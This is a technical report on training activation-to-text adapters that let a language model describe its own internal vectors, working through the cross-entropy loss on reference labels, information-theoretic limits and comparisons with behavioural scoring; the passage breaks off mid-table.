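# Cross-entropy on reference labels as a training signal for activation-to-text adapters, and how it compares with behavioural scoring

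## How a language model is made to describe its own activations

An activation-to-text adapter is a small trained component that lets a language model describe one of its own internal vectors in ordinary words. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent and how they compute. A language model computes with vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and since 2024 researchers have been getting models to translate them into sentences. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters to do this and leaves the model itself unchanged, while other groups retrain a copy of the model. In this report, a "reader" is any trained system of either kind that turns such a vector into text.

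Most activation-to-text adapters learn from activation vectors that are already paired with text, so what they learn depends a good deal on where the vectors and texts come from.

### Activation vectors, features and contrastive vectors

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list and adds something to it: an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP transforms what is there at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running total as the residual stream, a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Leaving out normalisation, the stream at layer ℓ is

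h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The list h at one layer and one token position is an activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind most of Pepper and colleagues' experiments, it holds 4,096 numbers. Each layer only adds to the values in the list, so a vector from halfway up the stack has the same length as the embedding of a word at the bottom. Every method below relies on being able to replace one with the other.

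Single entries of the vector make poor units of meaning, because one neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that re-expresses the vector in what researchers hope are better units. Its encoder turns h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction d for each entry in that list and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

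h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the squared gap between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the size of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs with up to 131,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 are non-zero at a time. Each entry is an SAE feature, also called a latent, and ideally stands for one concept.

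Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, which is a fixed vector of the same length as an activation vector, and an activity, which is a number the encoder computes at every token of a text. A reader of SAE features receives only the direction. Pepper and colleagues used 45,418 decoder directions from an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used directions from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the base version of the same model. They chose decoder directions over encoder ones because, they argued, the encoder's vectors serve the reconstruction task and may not preserve interpretable structure as well.

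Contrastive vectors can be computed without an autoencoder. Pepper and colleagues ran prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" through the model, took the activation at layer 19 at the last token before the answer, and subtracted its average over all topics. The subtraction removes most of what the prompts have in common and leaves a vector that is mostly about the topic. The topics were 49,637 article titles from Wikipedia's list of subjects a comprehensive encyclopedia should cover.

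### Where the labels come from

SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels. The practice goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the behaviour of neurons in the older and smaller GPT-2. OpenAI released explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 but called them imperfect.

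Paulo and colleagues applied the method to SAE features. They recorded every feature's activity over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it was active, marked the active tokens and their activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct what the snippets had in common. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", then narrowed to returns and reversals. The process is cheap, at about $200 per million features.

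The labels go wrong in fairly predictable ways. An explainer given only the snippets with the strongest activity tends to write a specific label that fits those but misses the rest of the feature's range. Drawing snippets evenly from all levels of activity can make the label so broad that it means little. The method mostly misses features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. Some features are also easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them, so an explainer given only those texts is unlikely to label them well. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

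The labels for the contrastive vectors came instead from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pepper and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia titles and asked for varied descriptions of each topic, which produced 6 to 20 per topic. Some of these labels were also wrong. "Left Ginza" is half of the scripture of Mandaeism, but some of Claude's descriptions called it a part of Tokyo's Ginza district. Claude then graded each set of descriptions for consistency, and this step removed less than 1 per cent of the topics.

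The writer of the label had no access to the vector in either case. An automated SAE label summarises some texts on which a feature was active, and a topic label paraphrases the title that went into the prompt. Both are indirect evidence of what the vector encodes, though usually good evidence, and a reader trained on them inherits their errors and omissions.

### One readout, step by step

In Pepper and colleagues' version, the prompt for describing a vector consists of a user's question, *What is the meaning of "X"?*, and the start of an answer, *The meaning of "X" is "*, which stops just after an opening quotation mark. X is a placeholder, a spare token from the model's vocabulary.

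The researcher first rescales the vector to length one and multiplies it by a number called the injection scale. If there is a trained adapter, it then transforms the result. The final vector replaces the placeholder's embedding at the bottom of the network. The model then runs as normal, continuing the sentence one token at a time until it closes the quotation mark. Since the wording of the prompt never changes, anything specific in the answer has to come from either the vector or the model's guesswork.

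Two groups published this method independently in early 2024. A model can summarise a passage in its prompt, so Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put an activation vector where the passage would have been. In most experiments with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they filled five placeholders with the same vector at layer 3. They checked the readouts with a text-based game in which objects change state, asking for an object's state from its vector alone. The answers were right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as those of a linear classifier trained on 100 labelled examples, although SelfIE used no training.

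*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gives the more general account. It defines a readout by the prompt into which the vector is inserted, the position and layer of the insertion, the model that runs the prompt, and the transformation applied to the vector beforehand. The transformation can be the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged, or it can be learned. An adapter in Pepper and colleagues' sense is a learned transformation of this kind.

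The best-known example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues traces the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the layers of Vicuna 13B. In the first two layers, the vector at the last token is described as Wales, a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 the description is of a royal title, and at layer 6 it is of Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers above the point of insertion keep computing and can add information the vector never held, which matters for everything built on the method. The layer 6 vector may contain Diana's dates, or it may contain only enough to identify her, with the model adding the dates from what it learned in training.

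Chen and colleagues encountered the same problem and proposed a way to measure it. They compare the probability the model gives each word of a description when the vector is in place with the probability it gives when the ordinary placeholder is there instead, keeping the preceding words the same. In the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the words "Mount Everest" should depend heavily on the vector, while the rest may just be what tends to follow that name.

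### Why untrained readout is unreliable

SelfIE and Patchscopes dealt mainly with activations from running text. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to SAE decoder directions, mostly in the small model Gemma 2B. A decoder direction has no natural length, so they had to choose an injection scale, and the choice strongly affected the results. At low scales the model produced explanations that contradicted one another, and they suspect the signal was too weak for the model to pick up. At high scales it gave vague descriptions, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". The best scale also differed from feature to feature. In Pepper and colleagues' summary of the finding, most vectors give accurate descriptions only within a narrow range of scales, but the text is just as fluent outside it.

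Untrained readout can still be useful. Kharlapenko and colleagues manually checked 100 features where Llama 70B had judged that the readouts disagreed with the existing automated labels. Judging leniently, they found 33 where only the readout was right and 9 where only the label was. Under a stricter standard, the counts were nearly equal, at 20 and 21. The labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written each one from a handful of examples. But the vectors clearly carried usable meaning, and the model could sometimes express it. The difficulty was knowing which of the 32 readouts per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, to believe.

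Pepper and colleagues, for example, scored each description of feature 41101 in the Goodfire SAE by its hit rate, which is how often texts written to match the description activate the feature.

| Reader | Injection scale | Description (shortened) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | a small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| Untrained | 2 | a device that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm | 17% |
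| Untrained | 3 | a formal meeting or announcement | 3% |
| Trained adapter | 1 | event listener and callback functions in code | 100% |

The feature responds to code that waits for an event and then reacts to it. Pepper and colleagues say they picked a flattering case. The second row is nearly right, since an alarm does wait for an event. But it reads no more convincingly than the mound of earth, and without the hit rates a researcher would have no good reason to prefer it.

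The readout is sensitive to the prompt as well as to scale. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) includes an untrained readout of whole documents from Qwen3-4B-Instruct's activations, averaged over the text. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt was the beginning of a scientific abstract, the outputs carried some topic information, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition.

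According to Barez and colleagues, failures like these likely occur because a pretrained model has never had to process a mid-layer vector in place of a word, and inserting one can push its later activations outside the range produced in training. The obvious remedy is training that makes the vector and the model compatible.

### Two families of trained reader

Some methods change the vector and keep the model frozen. The simplest adapter in Pepper and colleagues computes f(h) = αh + b, where the number α and the vector b are learned, for a total of 4,097 trained parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. The most flexible one multiplies h by a full matrix and has 16.8 million. Other methods change the model. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, so that it could respond to open-ended questions about activations. Karvonen,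 Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples, mixing questions about a model's hidden instructions with yes-or-no classification and with predicting the text just before or after the activations. They also scaled each inserted vector automatically to match the size of the activation already at that position, so the user doesn't have to choose a scale. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) combines the two approaches, using an adapter for each source model and a shared, fine-tuned decoder. An advantage of freezing the model is that the model describing the activations is exactly the one being studied. Fine-tuning allows more varied questions but adds many more trained parameters, which could pick up spurious patterns.

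Both families usually learn by cross-entropy training, which adjusts the reader to make the words of a reference text more probable given the vector. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that this training gives question-answering readers limited feedback on the quality of what they write. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that both adapters and fine-tuned models can learn to produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the vector, and Barez and colleagues report that such shortcuts are severe and prevalent in existing fine-tuned readers.

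Feature 41101 shows that a description can match its reference label without describing the vector accurately, and that the reverse sometimes happens too. The feature's label is "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features in the same SAE share, and texts written from that label activate the feature 2 per cent of the time. A reader that reproduced the label word for word would have a nearly perfect loss on this example, but a researcher would learn almost nothing about the vector from its output. The trained adapter, which learned from thousands of labels of the same kind, described the feature correctly instead. This example leaves open whether training on the labels improves accuracy about the vector or only the match to the labels.

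## How the cross-entropy training step works

What a training step measures partly determines whether training on labels makes descriptions more accurate. Pepper and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard loss for training language models.

### From the vector to the loss

Take an invented SAE feature with decoder direction h and the label "names of rivers". As in a readout, the training code first scales h to length one. The scalar affine adapter, the one with 4,097 parameters, then computes

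f(h) = αh + b.

The number α scales the vector and the list b shifts it, and both are the same for every vector in the dataset. In Pepper and colleagues' runs, α starts at 5 for the 8B model and 30 for the 70B model. Training then adjusts α, so they don't have to choose an injection scale at this stage, though they still try several scales when they use the finished adapter.

The result replaces the placeholder's embedding in the usual prompt, which stops just after an opening quotation mark. The training code then appends the label, a closing quotation mark and the end-of-turn token, a special token that ends a chat model's answer, whereas an ordinary readout would let the model generate text from this point. The closing quotation mark and end-of-turn token are included to train the adapter to steer the model towards writing one complete description and then stopping. The model processes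 the whole sequence in a single forward pass.

At every position in that sequence, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Attention covers only the current and earlier positions, so each prediction uses no later tokens. The output at the opening quotation mark is the prediction for "names", the output at "names" is the prediction for "of", and so on. One pass therefore gives the probability of every label token, each conditional on the correct tokens before it.

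In training, each prediction follows the label's earlier words, not the model's own. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the label begins with "names" and the model would have begun with "bodies of water", its second prediction still follows "names". In use, the model has to continue from whatever it has already written, which it never does in training.

For a label with tokens y₁ to y_T, counting the closing quotation mark and the end-of-turn token, the loss is

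L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | prompt with f(h) inserted, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token's penalty grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

The sum leaves out the model's predictions on the prompt. The prompt's wording never changes, so learning to predict it better would teach the adapter nothing about the vector. Excluding these positions is called masking. Other trained readers do the same. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to explain SAE features and computes the loss only over the explanation's tokens.

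Suppose the model gives the five tokens of the invented label these probabilities:

| Label token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| names | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| of | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| rivers | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| closing quotation mark | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| end of turn | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| **Average** | | **0.63** |

The label loss is 0.63 nats per token. Its exponential, the perplexity, is about 1.9, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. Half of the loss comes from the closing quotation mark, because the model put most of its probability there on words that would have continued the description. Doubling the quotation mark's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the average loss to 0.49, while making "rivers" certain would lower it only to 0.61.

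The model did not write a description during this calculation, and nothing checked whether texts about rivers activate the feature. If the label were wrong and the feature responded to names of mountains, the arithmetic would be the same, and the update would still push the adapter towards rivers.

### From the loss back to the adapter

The adapter sits at the bottom of the network, and the loss is computed at the top. The training code uses backpropagation to work out how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. To reach the adapter, the gradient has to pass back through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model's weights stay frozen.

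What arrives at the bottom is a list g of 4,096 numbers, one for each entry of the inserted vector. It gives the direction in which that vector should *not* move if this label is to become more probable. The gradients for the adapter follow in one line of calculus:

∂L/∂b = g and ∂L/∂α = g · h.

So the gradient for b is g, with no multiplication by h. Pepper and colleagues average over a batch of 256 pairs before each update, so b mostly changes in ways that help many labels at once. The gradient for α measures how much of the useful change lies along h. But α is a single number, so it can only scale every vector's contribution by the same factor.

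Pepper and colleagues compare their method with soft prompt optimisation, in which researchers train an input vector for a model whose weights are frozen. Without the term αh, the adapter would be a soft prompt, because it would insert the same learned vector b into every prompt.

Freezing the model saves a lot of memory, because the optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. That is 8,194 extra numbers for the scalar affine adapter, compared with about 16 billion for fine-tuning the whole 8B model. Freezing saves less computation, because the forward and backward passes still run through the full network. The code skips only the gradients for the model's weights, which would be roughly a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training.

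The adapter also needs few updates. The Goodfire dataset has 45,418 features, of which 4,541 are in the validation set. The rest make about 160 batches, and the longest runs go through them five times, for about 800 updates. The Wikipedia data have around 17 descriptions per topic, each used as a separate training pair, for a total of about 840,000. One pass through them takes about 3,300 updates. Pepper and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times the rate Karvonen and colleagues use to fine-tune their Activation Oracles.

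### Adapters from one parameter to 16.8 million

The training step is the same for any adapter that gradients can pass through. The main ones Pepper and colleagues tried are listed below, with parameter counts for a vector of length d = 4,096.

| Adapter | f(h) | Trained parameters | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | none | 0 |
| Scale-only | αh | 1 | 1 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | d + 1 | 4,097 |
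| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 4 | αh + UVᵀh + b | d + 1 + 2dr | 36,865 |
| Scalar affine + low-rank, r = 64 | αh + UVᵀh + b | d + 1 + 2dr | 528,385 |
| Low-rank only, r = 64 | UVᵀh + b | d + 2dr | 528,384 |
| Full-rank affine | Wh + b | d² + d | 16,781,312 |

In the low-rank term, Vᵀ takes r weighted sums of the entries of h, and U turns those r numbers back into a full-length vector. With r = 4, the adapter can add a correction for each of four properties of h, which are learned during training. The term αh keeps the rest of the vector intact. The low-rank-only version omits αh, so the model receives information about h only through the r numbers.

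A full matrix W has no such restriction. It can map each of 4,096 independent directions to any vector, and it includes all the other adapters as special cases. It has exactly 4,096 times as many parameters as the scalar affine adapter.

These differences matter because an adapter could lower the loss either by learning a general correction that makes mid-layer vectors readable to the model or by learning which labels go with which training vectors. Pepper and colleagues argue that the scalar affine adapter has little room for memorising, since it treats all directions alike. Any difference between two of its descriptions must come from the difference between the two vectors and how the frozen model processes it. The full matrix can treat each direction differently. It overfits badly on SAE features, but has the lowest validation loss of any adapter on the Wikipedia vectors.

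### Why training avoids writing descriptions

This step trains the system to write descriptions without having it generate any, mainly because word probabilities change smoothly and so give the optimiser a slope to follow. If b changes by a tiny amount, the probability of "rivers" also changes by a tiny amount, and backpropagation can calculate by how much. The same change in b would nearly always leave generated text as it was and occasionally swap one word for another, so backpropagation can't calculate a slope from the text. Training on rewards computed from generated text is possible, but it requires estimating the slope from many samples.

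Teacher forcing is also faster than generating a label. A model needs each token before it can generate the next, so a 20-token label takes 20 sequential steps. Scoring a reference label takes one pass because all its tokens are already known.

Judging the description also takes computation. In Pepper and colleagues' version of generation scoring, the model writes ten very short conversations to fit a description. Each conversation then goes through the model again, and the SAE's encoder shows whether the feature was active anywhere in it. To score one description for each vector in a training batch, the model would have to write 256 descriptions and 2,560 conversations, then process every conversation again. The cross-entropy step takes one forward and one backward pass over 256 short sequences.

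A drawback of cross-entropy is that it needs a reference text for every vector, and it measures only how well the model predicts that text. A behavioural score doesn't need a reference text, because it measures how well the description matches the feature's activity.

### What the training costs

Pepper and colleagues report these training times per adapter on Nvidia A100 GPUs:

| Model size | Time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
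|---|---|---|---|
| 7B–14B | 4–6 hours | 1 | 4–6 |
| 32B | 6–8 hours | 2 | 12–16 |
| 70B–72B | 9–15 hours | 3 | 27–45 |

The paper estimates 50 to 80 GPU-hours for all its training and about 72 for generation scoring alone, 59 of them for the 70B model. The scoring figures are partly extrapolated from the speed measured on the 8B model, assuming that speed falls in proportion to model size.

On these totals, scoring used about as much compute as training. But training went through most of the labelled features, in some runs several times, while scoring covered only held-out features. For the 8B Goodfire SAE, the validation set is a tenth of the features. Scoring every training example on every pass would therefore have taken many times more compute than scoring the held-out features did.

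The figures for the 70B model are inconsistent. The paper's discussion section gives about 10 GPU-hours for training, but 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs is 27 to 45 GPU-hours. The lower figure would make sense if it counted elapsed hours instead of GPU-hours, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The total of 50 to 80 GPU-hours is also hard to reconcile with the table. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters for four sizes of Qwen-2.5, which would take 47 to 73 GPU-hours at the table's rates, leaving very little for all the Llama and Gemma adapters.

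Training an adapter takes little compute by any of these figures, and fine-tuning a reader doesn't take very much either. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma-2-9B, both on the newer H100. Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on H200s, which are newer still. Their training set had about 65 million tokens.

### The same loss in other readers

Fine-tuned readers learn from the same kind of loss, but the gradient updates parameters inside the model instead of those of an adapter. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune "explainer models", partly on the same Llama Scope features that Pepper and colleagues used. Several other readers use LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to it. This product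 has the same form as the low-rank term UVᵀ in the adapters, but it is added inside the model, usually to many matrices at once.

| Reader | Where the vector enters | Reference text | What an update changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper and colleagues | replaces a token embedding | SAE label or topic description | the adapter only |
| Li and colleagues | embedding layer | SAE label, or the result of an experiment | the whole explainer, or LoRA matrices |
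| Meng and colleagues | added to four prompt tokens at a chosen layer | filtered SAE label | the layers above that point and the output layer |
| Pan and colleagues | replaces activations in a copy of the model | answer to a question | LoRA matrices |
| Karvonen and colleagues | added after the second layer | answers and neighbouring text | LoRA matrices |

Li and colleagues insert the feature's direction into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word, in a question such as what the feature means at a given layer. They tried full fine-tuning and LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B and got almost the same results. Their loss, as written, is the negative log-probability of the whole explanation. This is a sum over tokens, so long explanations carry more weight than they do in the average that Pepper and colleagues use.

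When the explainer is a different model, its vectors may have a different number of dimensions from those of the model it explains. In that case, Li and colleagues convert the vectors with a matrix for each layer, trained along with the explainer on the same loss. With Llama-3.1-70B explaining the 8B model, they compared starting from random matrices with starting from matrices already trained to match the two models' activations on web text. The pretrained matrices raised the explanations' agreement with the reference labels, as rated by a judge model, from 64 to 74 out of 100.

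The same paper also applies cross-entropy to references that record what a model did, rather than another model's summary of some texts. In one task, the researchers replace some of a model's activations with those from another sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and record whether the most likely answer changes and to what. The explainer learns to predict this outcome as a sentence. The loss is the same, but matching these references means predicting the result correctly, so how well a low loss indicates truth depends heavily on where the references came from.

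Meng and colleagues insert the vector higher up and train only what comes after it. They add the feature's direction to the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, at the layer the SAE was trained on:

h′ = h + 0.2 · n · v.

Here v is the direction scaled to length one and n is the average length of the activations at those four positions, so the added vector is always a fifth of that average length. All layers up to and including the insertion point stay frozen, which keeps the space in which the SAE's directions are defined unchanged and lets the backward pass stop there. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the vector enters at layer 16, so training still changes about three-quarters of the layers. The largest training set had 48,000 labels, which gives 12,000 updates in one pass at a batch size of four.

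*SAEVerbalizer* also has a component called an adapter, but it translates directions from one language model's space into another's, so that a reader trained for the 27B model can describe features of a smaller one. Meng and colleagues train it on pairs of activations from the same text by minimising the squared difference. This training uses neither labels nor cross-entropy.

In LatentQA, the reference text is an answer to a question. Pan and colleagues put an instruction, such as to adopt a persona, in front of an ordinary prompt and have GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then patch activations from the ordinary prompt into a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy to make the reference answer more probable. Because the activations come from text after the instruction, the copy has to recover the instruction's effect on later tokens.

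Karvonen and colleagues first inserted activations as LatentQA does, by replacing the ones at the placeholders. During training, the activations at those positions grew before they reached the insertion point, to 20 times their normal length when insertion was after the first layer and 100,000 times when it was after the second. They therefore switched to adding the vector, scaled to match the length of the existing activation. They kept inserting after the second layer because this gave about 10 per cent lower training loss on Llama-3.3-70B and did better in all three of their evaluations of that model. For the two smaller models, the choice of layer made no significant difference to the loss.

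The adapter's LoRA matrices have rank 64 and are applied to every linear layer, giving roughly 175 million trained parameters in Qwen3-8B. In one training task, the model predicts up to 20 tokens of text from the activations of up to 20 neighbouring tokens. This task needs no annotator because the reference label is the text itself. The label therefore can't be a bad summary, but it also doesn't describe the activation.

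Pepper and colleagues directly compared the two approaches by training rank-4 LoRA readers on their own datasets. On held-out Goodfire features, LoRA had a hit rate of 62.3 per cent, against 59.2 for the scalar affine adapter. On Wikipedia topics, a search using the reader's description ranked the right topic first 81.6 per cent of the time with LoRA and 82.9 per cent with the full-rank adapter. So for short descriptions of single concepts, changing the model's weights gained little over training 4,097 numbers at its input. The comparison doesn't cover open-ended questions, which these adapters weren't trained to answer.

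## What a lower loss rewards

An adapter's loss on reference labels can fall because the model interprets the activation vector more accurately, or because it has learned the labels' typical openings, length and capitalisation. Even a perfect interpreter would have some loss, since a labeller asked twice about the same feature would often word the answer differently. Information theory helps to separate these effects.

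### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Suppose that for a vector h the labeller writes label y with probability p(y | h), and the reader gives that label probability q(y | h). The reader's loss on the whole label is −ln q(y | h). Adding and subtracting ln p(y | h) splits it in two:

−ln q(y | h) = −ln p(y | h) + ln [p(y | h) / q(y | h)].

Averaged over all labels and vectors, this becomes

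expected loss = H(Y | h) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(Y | h), the entropy of the labels given the vector, measures how unpredictable a label remains to someone who knows the vector and all the labeller's habits. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the labeller's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two agree. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) puts the same result in terms of compression. The loss is the number of nats needed to encode the label using the reader's predictions, and on average no code is shorter than the one based on the true probabilities.

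Training can change only the KL term, so the reader with the lowest possible loss imitates the labeller perfectly, including the labeller's vagueness and mistakes.

The Wikipedia data allow a rough estimate of the entropy term. Each topic has about 17 descriptions. If they are all different and equally likely, even an adapter that had memorised them would have to spread its probability over them, giving a loss of ln 17, or about 2.8 nats, per description. Most SAE features have only one label, so we can't tell from those labels how much the wording would vary if the labeller tried again.

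These quantities are for whole labels. Dividing them by the average number of tokens per label gives nats per token, as long as the loss is averaged over all the tokens in the dataset, pooled across labels.

### A toy case with a generic label

Take an invented group of similar vectors, all for features that are active on code. The labeller has called 60 per cent of them "code snippets". The rest have one of four specific labels ("event handlers", "import statements", "loop counters" or "error messages"), at 10 per cent each. If the reader can't tell the vectors in the group apart, it gets its lowest loss by reproducing those shares:

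0.6 × ln(1/0.6) + 4 × 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 1.23 nats per label.

Any other set of probabilities gives a higher loss. For example, assigning 96 per cent to "code snippets" and 1 per cent to each specific phrase raises the loss to 1.87 nats, because the large increase in loss on the specific labels outweighs the reduction on the generic one.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, then produces "code snippets" for every vector in the group. The reader still gives the specific phrases some probability, but a researcher who looks only at the greedy output won't see them.

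Now suppose each vector belongs to one of the four specific kinds, all equally common, and the labeller uses the generic phrase 60 per cent of the time whatever the kind. A reader that learns to recognise the kinds can assign 60 per cent probability to "code snippets" and 40 per cent to the right specific phrase, which lowers its loss to 0.67 nats. It extracts much more information from the vector than before, but greedy decoding still produces "code snippets" every time.

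A researcher would probably prefer a reader that put 90 per cent probability on the right specific phrase and 10 per cent on the generic one. That reader's loss is 1.42 nats, which is higher than the loss of the reader that doesn't distinguish between the vectors.

The outcome depends on how often the labeller uses the generic phrase. If that phrase made up only 40 per cent of the labels, a reader that recognised the kinds would assign the specific phrase a probability of 60 per cent, and greedy decoding would produce the specific phrase.

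Real labels repeat a great deal. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE features from two small models that experts had labelled by hand. The features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent share a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 of them. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the average label supplies 6.65, which leaves the equivalent of about seven candidates. McCann expects automated labels to be at least as repetitive but did not test this. The "plural nouns" labels may well all be true, but a reader with a perfect loss on this dataset would write the same two words for all 101 features, although the experts noted separately that some are active in algebra and others in several languages.

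### How much the vector can contribute

The best predictor that ignores the vector gives every label its overall frequency in the data. Its expected loss is H(Y), the entropy of the labels. A reader's gain over that predictor is

H(Y) − expected loss = H(Y) − H(Y | h) − KL(p ‖ q) = I(Y; h) − KL(p ‖ q).

I(Y; h) is the mutual information between labels and vectors, the average amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Because the KL term can't be negative, the gain can't exceed the mutual information. This is the Barber–Agakov bound, one of several that Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) review in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) has a short proof of the bound in the form used here.

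In the toy case, knowing the kind of vector helps only with the 40 per cent of labels that are specific, where it determines which of four options is correct. The mutual information is therefore 0.4 × ln 4, or 0.55 nats, which is the most any reader can gain from the vectors.

Each of McCann's features has exactly one label, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the labels, 6.65 bits or 4.6 nats. A predictor that knew the label frequencies but saw no vectors would have a loss of 2.0 nats on the most common label, "plural nouns", and 6.6 nats on a label that occurs once. Reading the vector can therefore reduce the loss about three times as much on a unique label as on the most common one.

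The bound applies to new vectors. On training features with one label each, a lookup table could bring the loss to zero without generalising. Pepper and colleagues' full-rank adapter partly memorised its training features on Llama Scope, with a loss of 0.64 on those features and 1.743 on held-out ones.

It also applies only to gains over the best predictor that ignores the vector. An untrained reader usually predicts much worse than a table of label frequencies, so an improvement over it can be far larger than the mutual information. Poole and colleagues note that the entropy needed for the comparison is often unknown. Label datasets have the same problem, because most held-out labels are new strings that do not appear in the training data and so have no frequency in the table.

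*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a more practical baseline. It compares the lowest loss that a limited family of predictors can reach with the input and without it. For the scalar affine adapter, the version without the input is b alone, which is a soft prompt. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes a similar comparison by training one classifier on a model's representations and another on zeros in their place. An adapter experiment would likewise need to train b separately, because a b trained alongside αh was never optimised to work without it.

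An adapter is supposed to make the information in a vector easier for a given model to use. This processing can increase usable information, but it can't add mutual information.

### Comparing true and shuffled vectors

Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. A researcher shuffles the vectors among the held-out labels and computes the loss again. If the loss barely changes, the reader has learned what labels look like but uses little information from the vectors, however low its loss is. This is a realistic worry, since *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a reader's answers can come from its own knowledge rather than the activation.

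The size of the gap between the two losses is harder to interpret. Suppose a reader in the toy case assigns 60 per cent probability to "code snippets", 37 per cent to the right specific phrase and 1 per cent to each of the other three.

| Vectors supplied | Loss per label |
|---|---|
| The right ones | 0.70 |
| None (best possible predictor) | 1.23 |
| Shuffled within the group | 1.79 |

The gap between right and shuffled vectors is 1.08 nats, almost twice the information that the vectors carry about the labels. About half of the gap comes from the right vector lowering the loss, and the rest comes from wrong vectors raising it by making the reader confident in wrong predictions. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) proves that this gap is never smaller than the mutual information when the predictor uses the true conditional probabilities. For a learned predictor, the guarantee holds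 only if it fits the data well enough. So a clear gap shows that the reader uses the vector, but it doesn't measure how much information the vector carries.

It also matters which vectors are swapped. Replacing a code feature with a river feature tests only whether the reader has the broad subject right. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use much closer swaps, although they swap written explanations instead of vectors. A separate model answers a question about the source text using only the explanation. The score is how much the log-probability of the right answer falls when the explanation is replaced with one from a similar text that has a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero. In their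 runs, the score rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates, so the explanations were picking up details as well as topics. The same kind of swap would work for adapters, for example by replacing an event-handler feature with an import-statement feature.

Meng and colleagues came close to removing the vector when they retrained their reader with the injected direction at 1 per cent of the average activation length instead of 20 per cent. On 1,000 held-out features, the share of explanations that a judge model matched to the reference fell from 52.3 to 18.9 per cent, so the reader clearly depended on the vector. Even a faint vector carries some information, so 18.9 per cent isn't the score the reader would get by guessing.

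### What the loss pays for, token by token

The loss weights every label token equally, whether it carries content or style. For the earlier label "names of rivers", one hypothetical reader might identify the subject but predict a different wording, such as "large streams of water". Another might predict the usual wording of these labels but mistake the rivers for mountains.

| Label token | Right subject, unusual wording | Wrong subject, usual wording |
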